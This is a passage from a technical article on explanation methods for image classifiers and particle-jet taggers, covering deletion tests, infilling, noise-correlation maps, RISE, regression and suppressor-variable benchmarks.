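Averaging m over many images gives a picture in the same format as a correlation map. Averaging the absolute value of the change is safer, because increases and decreases can otherwise cancel, as they do in the balanced two-pixel example.

An analyst can also check a map by editing the image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed a deletion test in *RISE*. It removes pixels one after another, starting with the most important on the map, and tracks the classifier's probability for the original class. If the map correctly shows what the classifier uses, the probability should fall quickly. For the three-pixel classifier x₁ − x₂, a correlation map would fail at the first step, because its strongest pixel is x₃ and removing x₃ doesn't change the classifier's output.

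### Choosing what to put in the gap

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a removed region has to be replaced with something, and the replacement can itself affect the output. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if pixels are restored to a blank canvas in an oval shape, a classifier may label the result a balloon. Blurring a region avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from what remains.

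Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, show that checking a map by changing the image can mislead. For a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, the network VGG19 gave the correct species a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with values drawn from a normal distribution lowered this to 0.19. Replacing a patch of background in the same way lowered it further, to 0.16. Yi and colleagues attribute the second fall to the edited image being strange, not to the background being important.

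Erasing pixels from a jet image can produce a jet that cannot occur in the sample, even though zero is a natural value for an empty pixel. For example, if a W jet has two subjets of 125 GeV each, erasing the second leaves a jet with half the momentum and almost no mass. The W taggers were trained only on jets with a momentum of at least 250 GeV and a mass of at least 65 GeV. Moving the erased energy to the leading subjet would restore the momentum but not the mass. A change in output would still show that the network depends on the erased pixels, but the size of the change would describe the network's behaviour on a jet outside the sample.

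Yi and colleagues address this by filling the gap with plausible values. They trained a second network to generate possible contents for a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the surrounding 24 by 24, then averaged the classifier's output over several samples. They score each patch by the logarithm of the ratio between the original probability and the average probability after filling. With this filling, changing the background behind the ptarmigan made little difference, and the map picked out the bird. In a photograph of a parachute that VGG19 had labelled a balloon, the orange fabric counted as evidence for a balloon and the ropes as evidence against.

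Plausible filling changes the question, however. Yi and colleagues note that a region scores highly only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. This is why they used patches instead of single pixels, whose neighbours usually give them away. The three-pixel example shows the consequence. There, x₁ is the label plus noise, x₂ is the noise alone and x₃ is a less noisy copy of the label. The table gives the accuracy of the classifier x₁ − x₂ after an edit to one pixel in every image:

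| Edited pixel | r on the map | Set to zero | Value taken from another image | Plausible value given the other two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.45 | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| x₂ | 0 | 69% | 64% | 97% |
| x₃ | 0.89 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Taking values from other images is called permutation, which Fisher and colleagues use in their measure of reliance. It keeps each pixel's own distribution realistic but breaks its links with the other pixels, which plausible filling preserves. Since x₃ nearly always reveals the label, and the label together with x₁ reveals x₂, plausible filling usually gives x₂ its correct value and the output rarely changes. Plausible filling can therefore have a small effect even when the classifier uses a pixel, because the rest of the image may contain the same information.

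### Correlation with random inputs

The formula for a correlation map can also measure how much a classifier relies on each pixel, if the analyst controls the inputs. Pixels in ordinary images vary together, so one pixel can get credit for another's effect. The analyst can prevent this by adding independent random noise to every pixel and correlating the output with the noise instead of the original intensities.

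Let ε be normal noise with the same standard deviation σ at each pixel, independent between pixels and from the images. Stein's lemma then gives

Cov(ε, c(x + ε)) = σ² × (the average gradient of the noise-averaged output)

Every pixel's noise has the same standard deviation, so converting these covariances to correlations only rescales the map, which is still proportional to the average gradient. For the classifier x₁ − x₂, with noise added to a single image, the correlations are 0.71, −0.71 and 0, which match its weights of 1, −1 and 0 up to scale. The method also works if the output jumps at a threshold, because averaging over the noise smooths the jump.

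Weak noise keeps the images realistic, but its effect is hard to detect among the ordinary differences between images, so the analyst needs more images. Strong noise gives a clear result but makes the images unrealistic. In jet images, even weak noise puts energy in pixels that are normally empty, and some of that energy is negative.

Vision scientists have used this logic on people for decades. In a typical experiment, an observer looks at a noisy screen many times and reports whether a faint target is present. The experimenter averages the noise patterns separately for each combination of target and response, then combines the averages to see which parts of the screen influenced the answer. *Classification images* (Murray, 2011) reviews fifteen years of this work. Neurophysiologists similarly average the images that preceded a nerve cell's spikes.

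Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied both techniques to image classifiers and described a classification image as a correlation map between noise and response. With only two responses, the map reduces to the average noise before one response minus the average noise before the other, by the same algebra that turned the label map into a difference between class averages. (The correlation formula they print multiplies two averages that are both zero, so it must be a slip for the average of a product.)

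Borji and Lin fed a million images of pure noise to a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy. The average noise patterns for the digits 0 to 7 looked like those digits, while the patterns for a logistic regression did not. But when they classified real digits by finding the best-matching pattern, accuracy was 47.6 per cent with the regression's patterns and 25.8 per cent with the network's, against 10 per cent for guessing. So a map that looks right to a person is not necessarily the better description of a classifier.

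The network may score low partly because its gradient differs between noise and real digits, whereas the regression's weights are the same for every input. Pure noise is also a strange input, and the network labelled most of it as an 8. Another network, trained on 1,000 kinds of photograph, never used 564 of its labels on a million synthetic images, even though those images had some photograph-like structure. Adding the noise to real images keeps the test closer to the images the classifier is meant to handle.

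A pixel that influences the response can still have a correlation near zero, although Borji and Lin state that such correlations occur where the image has no influence. Independent noise prevents the cancellation that left x₂ blank on the ordinary map, but curved responses and balanced interactions can still produce a zero.

### Random masks

Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, randomises which parts of one photograph are visible. A program draws a coarse grid in which each cell is kept with probability *p*, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the photograph, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the photograph by it. After repeating this with many masks, it scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel was kept:

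S = E[c | pixel kept]

In one example, a network found both sheep and a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the reading of S as an average over kept pixels is exact only without the smooth enlargement, which produces partly dimmed pixels. In that simpler case, RISE is a correlation map in disguise. Let M be 1 when the pixel is kept and 0 when it is masked. The covariance of M with the output is p(S − c̄), so their correlation is

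r = [(S − c̄) / sd(c)] × √(p / (1 − p))

This is the earlier formula for a sparse pixel, with "kept" in place of "active". Since *p*, c̄ and sd(c) are the same for all pixels, the RISE scores and the correlations give the same picture on different scales. But the program sets M at random, independently of the rest of the image, so a high correlation reflects an effect on the output rather than a feature that happens to accompany the pixel.

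Because the method masks whole cells at once, a pixel still shares credit with others in its cell. Petsiuk and colleagues accept this because masking isolated pixels can cause large, erratic changes in the output, and the number of possible masks would be enormous. A physicist could apply the same procedure to thousands of aligned jets and correlate the mask with the output across all of them. The result would look like a correlation map but would measure the classifier's reliance on each pixel, although the problem of unrealistic jets would remain.

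### Regressing the output on all pixels

If running the classifier on altered images is impossible, an analyst can try to remove the inherited credit by calculation. Fitting the output with a linear combination of all pixels at once gives coefficients β that satisfy Cov(x, c) = Kβ, where K is the table of covariances between pixels. For the classifier x₁ − x₂, the three equations are

5β₁ + 4β₂ + β₃ = 1

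4β₁ + 4β₂ = 0

β₁ + 1.25β₃ = 1

The middle equation gives β₂ = −β₁. Substituting this into the top equation gives β₁ + β₃ = 1, which is consistent with the bottom equation only if β₃ = 0. The coefficients are therefore 1, −1 and 0, the same as the classifier's weights. Borji and Lin point out that neurophysiologists make the same correction when their images are not white noise.

For a nonlinear network, regression is much less reliable. If two neighbouring pixels have a correlation of ρ, the sampling error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as large as it would be for uncorrelated pixels. That factor is 7 for a correlation of 0.99 and 22 for 0.999. The data determine the sum of the two coefficients well, but hardly constrain how it is divided between them. In one sample the left pixel may get a large positive coefficient and the right one a large negative coefficient, and in the next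 sample the signs may be reversed. A penalty on large coefficients stabilises the result by spreading the weight across both pixels, whichever one the classifier uses.

Two classifiers can use different pixels and still give the same output for every image in a dataset, so no regression on those images can distinguish them. In the earlier example, every jet had a total energy of 400 GeV, so a classifier that returned the energy outside the centre gave the same output as one that returned 400 GeV minus the energy at the centre. Brightening only the central pixel would distinguish them, because only the second classifier's output would fall.

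Like the map, regression misses balanced interactions, and it gives both pixels of the balanced pair a coefficient of zero. A low share of explained variance is a useful warning. The regression explains 100 per cent of the output's variance for x₁ − x₂ and none for the balanced pair.

### Comparisons with a known answer

For a real network, there is rarely a correct map to compare with. Several researchers have therefore built artificial problems in which they decide which pixels carry information about the class. Wilming and colleagues solved the smallest such problem exactly. One feature contains the label plus noise with standard deviation s₁, the other contains only noise with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have a correlation ρ. The best linear classifier gives them the weights

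w₁ = α and w₂ = −αρs₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (ρs₁/s₂)²)

From these weights they derived what each explanation method would return. Pixel flipping removes a feature and measures the increase in squared error, which gives the suppressor a score of α²ρ²s₁². Permutation gives it twice that score, because the shuffled values add new noise and also fail to cancel the noise in the other feature. The table applies the formulas to one of their illustrations, with s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8.

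| Method | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Pixel flipping | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Covariance with the output | 0.91 | 0 |

(The paper's formula for the informative feature's covariance omits the variance of the label, which the figure of 0.91 includes.)

The gradient ranks the suppressor slightly above the informative feature. Integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and the widely used methods LIME and SHAP also assign importance to the suppressor. Every method that assigns it none uses the statistics of the data as well as the classifier.

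Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test that included the correlation map itself, in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They used the same layout as Haufe's earlier brain-imaging simulation, in which a distractor overlaps part of the signal. They trained logistic regressions on 100 data sets at several signal strengths and measured how often each method ranked a pixel with signal above a pixel without it. Covariance patterns scored almost perfectly when the signal was strong. Pearson correlation came second, with more variable results, because the distractor again weakened the correlation where it overlapped the signal. Permutation methods and LIME levelled off at around 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

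The feature importance ranking measure of Zien and colleagues scored as well as covariance, while the Pearson correlation map came second. This is puzzling because, in the form used here, the measure equals the correlation with the classifier's output times a constant, so it must rank pixels in the same order as a map of that correlation. The paper defines its Pearson map with the classifier's output but describes the results as correlations with the class label. If the results are for the label version, a map of correlation with the output may deserve a higher score than the Pearson map received.

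Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to nonlinear problems. Their images have 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. There are four versions:

- Linear: a T at the top left marks one class and an L at the bottom right marks the other.
- Multiplicative: the shapes are in the same places but change the strength of the background noise instead of adding brightness.
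- Moving: one shape appears at a random position and rotation.
- Interacting: both shapes are always present, each bright or dark, and the class depends on whether they match.

The networks solved these problems well. On white-noise backgrounds, the convolutional network was right 90.1 per cent of the time on the linear version and always right on the other three. Clark and colleagues then compared sixteen explanation methods by how much of the importance each placed on the shapes and how far from the shapes it placed the rest. No method was best overall. Smoothing the background correlates its pixels and turns some of them into suppressors, and it lowered the scores in most cases. With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge-detection filter beat nearly all the methods on the moving and interacting shapes. The filter doesn't use the classifier, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't prove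 that a method describes the classifier. Explanations also differed greatly between networks with similar accuracy.

A correlation map would do well only on the linear version. For the interacting shapes, each pixel is bright in half the images of both classes, so a classifier that is always right has a blank map. For the multiplicative version with artificial noise, the shapes change how much a pixel varies but not its average, so the map is also blank. For the moving shapes, each pixel is about equally likely to belong to a T or an L, so any colours would be very faint.

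More recent methods are designed to keep the covariance pattern's advantage on nonlinear problems. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the XAI-TRIS images and brain scans with artificial lesions. The scans are closer to a medical application because the lesions have irregular shapes and appear against anatomical backgrounds.

### Does a suppressor deserve credit?

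All these benchmarks count it as an error when a method marks a suppressor as important. Haufe and colleagues defend this with the earlier rule that an input may count as important only if it is associated with the target, which they call the statistical association property. They argue that people who use explanations to check a model against expert knowledge, discover new associations or choose interventions all assume that the explanations follow this rule. A doctor who sees a high score for an irrelevant measurement might reject a good model, or wrongly conclude that the measurement is linked to the disease.

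Haufe and colleagues also reject the usual evidence for methods that credit suppressors. Many researchers test an explanation by removing the highlighted inputs and checking that performance falls. Removing a suppressor also lowers performance, so a method can pass this test by highlighting suppressors, which Haufe and colleagues consider wrong.

But the result is correct as an account of what the classifier relies on. The linear benchmark's own paper distinguishes inputs that influence a model from inputs associated with the target, and it counts the suppressor as influential. Haufe and colleagues also accept that a developer may want to know all the features a model uses, for instance to remove the unused ones. The doctor is wrong to treat a statement about the model as a statement about the disease.

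Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "intervention". In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the first input equals the target minus the second input, and the model adds the two inputs to recover the target. They write that interventions on the second input would not affect the output. That is true of an intervention in the world, since raising the second quantity by 1 lowers the first by 1 and the sum stays the same. An error in the data, such as one from a faulty detector cell or badly simulated pixels, is a different kind of intervention. If a faulty cell adds 1 to the recorded value of the second input only, the output rises by 1.

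XAI-TRIS also shows that association with the target is an awkward standard for pixels that work in combination. Each pixel of the interacting shapes is independent of the class on its own, like a suppressor, and is informative only together with others. Clark and colleagues count these pixels as important because they built the classes from them, but under a strict reading of the statistical association property, a method that highlighted them would be wrong.

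Measuring how much a classifier relies on an input does not show why it uses that input. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute to predict performance, or to remove the attribute's effect from another input. A label map can help narrow down the reason. If changing a pixel strongly affects the output but the pixel is blank on the label map, the pixel is probably a suppressor, part of an interaction, or something the classifier should not be using.

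### Taggers that read particles

The best jet taggers no longer work on pixel grids. Physicists moved from images to networks that take a list or graph of particles, and both ATLAS and CMS now use such taggers (Patel and Ganguly, 2026, *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging*). Pixel maps can't be used for these taggers, but physicists can still compute correlations with properties of the whole jet.

Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, did this for a small version of ParticleNet trained to separate quark jets from gluon jets. The network summarises each jet in 64 numbers just before its final layers. Vent and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the uncorrelated combinations of these numbers that vary most from jet to jet. A classifier given only the top five combinations performed as well as the full network, which correctly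 ordered 90 per cent of random pairs of a quark jet and a gluon jet.

They then correlated each combination with standard jet variables. The first closely tracked the number of particles, with an absolute correlation of about 0.95. The second tracked how widely the energy spreads around the jet's axis, and the third tracked how evenly the particles share the momentum. To check for curved relations, they compared the mutual information with the value that the same correlation would imply for normally distributed variables. For the number of particles, the two values were nearly equal (1.19 and 1.16), so the correlation captured almost the whole relation. For the jet's width, the mutual information with the first combination was 0.64, well above the 0.40 implied by the correlation.

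Inherited credit appears here too. In a second, nonlinear compression of the 64 numbers, one component correlated strongly with a measure of how unevenly the particles share the momentum. The correlation disappeared when Vent and colleagues removed the part of the measure that depends on the number of particles.

They also trained a classifier on a few of the standard variables and explained it with Shapley values. Narrow jets are typical of quarks, yet a small width counted as evidence for a gluon. They call this result misleading and attribute it to the method varying the width as if it were independent of the number of particles. The problem eased when they replaced the width with a less correlated variable. But a narrow jet with many particles is typical of gluons, so the sign could also accurately describe how the classifier's output changes when only the width changes. The dispute over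 suppressors therefore applies to physics variables as well as pixels.

Patel and Ganguly compared three explanation methods on three taggers: ParticleNet, the Particle Transformer and LundNet. They represented each jet as a graph of its successive splittings, each with an angle and a relative transverse momentum. GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction. GNNShap divides the credit among the graph's connections using Shapley values. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's internal layers.

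Patel and Ganguly tested the explanations by deletion. When GNNShap was used to explain the Particle Transformer, removing the highlighted connections from Higgs boson and top quark jets usually destroyed the network's confidence in the correct class, while keeping only those connections preserved it. This is much closer to a test of reliance than any correlation map, although it doesn't isolate the effect of a top quark's third subjet. For ordinary jets, removing the highlighted part made little difference. They explain that such jets have no single hard splitting for the network to depend on, and that what remains still looks like an ordinary jet.

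The three methods often gave different results. On the Particle Transformer, GNNShap concentrated on the hard splittings from the heavy particle's decay, while the other two also gave weight to soft radiation. Patel and Ganguly conclude that no method is best for every network and recommend using several.

Patel and Ganguly's claims about what the networks have learned go further than their evidence. For Higgs jets, they averaged the logarithm of the splittings' relative transverse momentum, weighting each splitting by its GNNShap importance, and found a correlation of 0.65 with the two-prong measure τ₂₁. They describe the Particle Transformer as approaching "functional equivalence" with τ₂₁, but that correlation accounts for only 42 per cent of the variance. Some of the correlation may come from the jets alone, since the momenta of a jet's splittings are related to τ₂₁ whatever the network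 does. Repeating the calculation with equal weights for all splittings would show how much the GNNShap weights add. Patel and Ganguly acknowledge that a strong correlation does not prove that a network computes τ₂₁ internally. They also used a single simulation, and name a comparison between two simulation programs as the most important next step.
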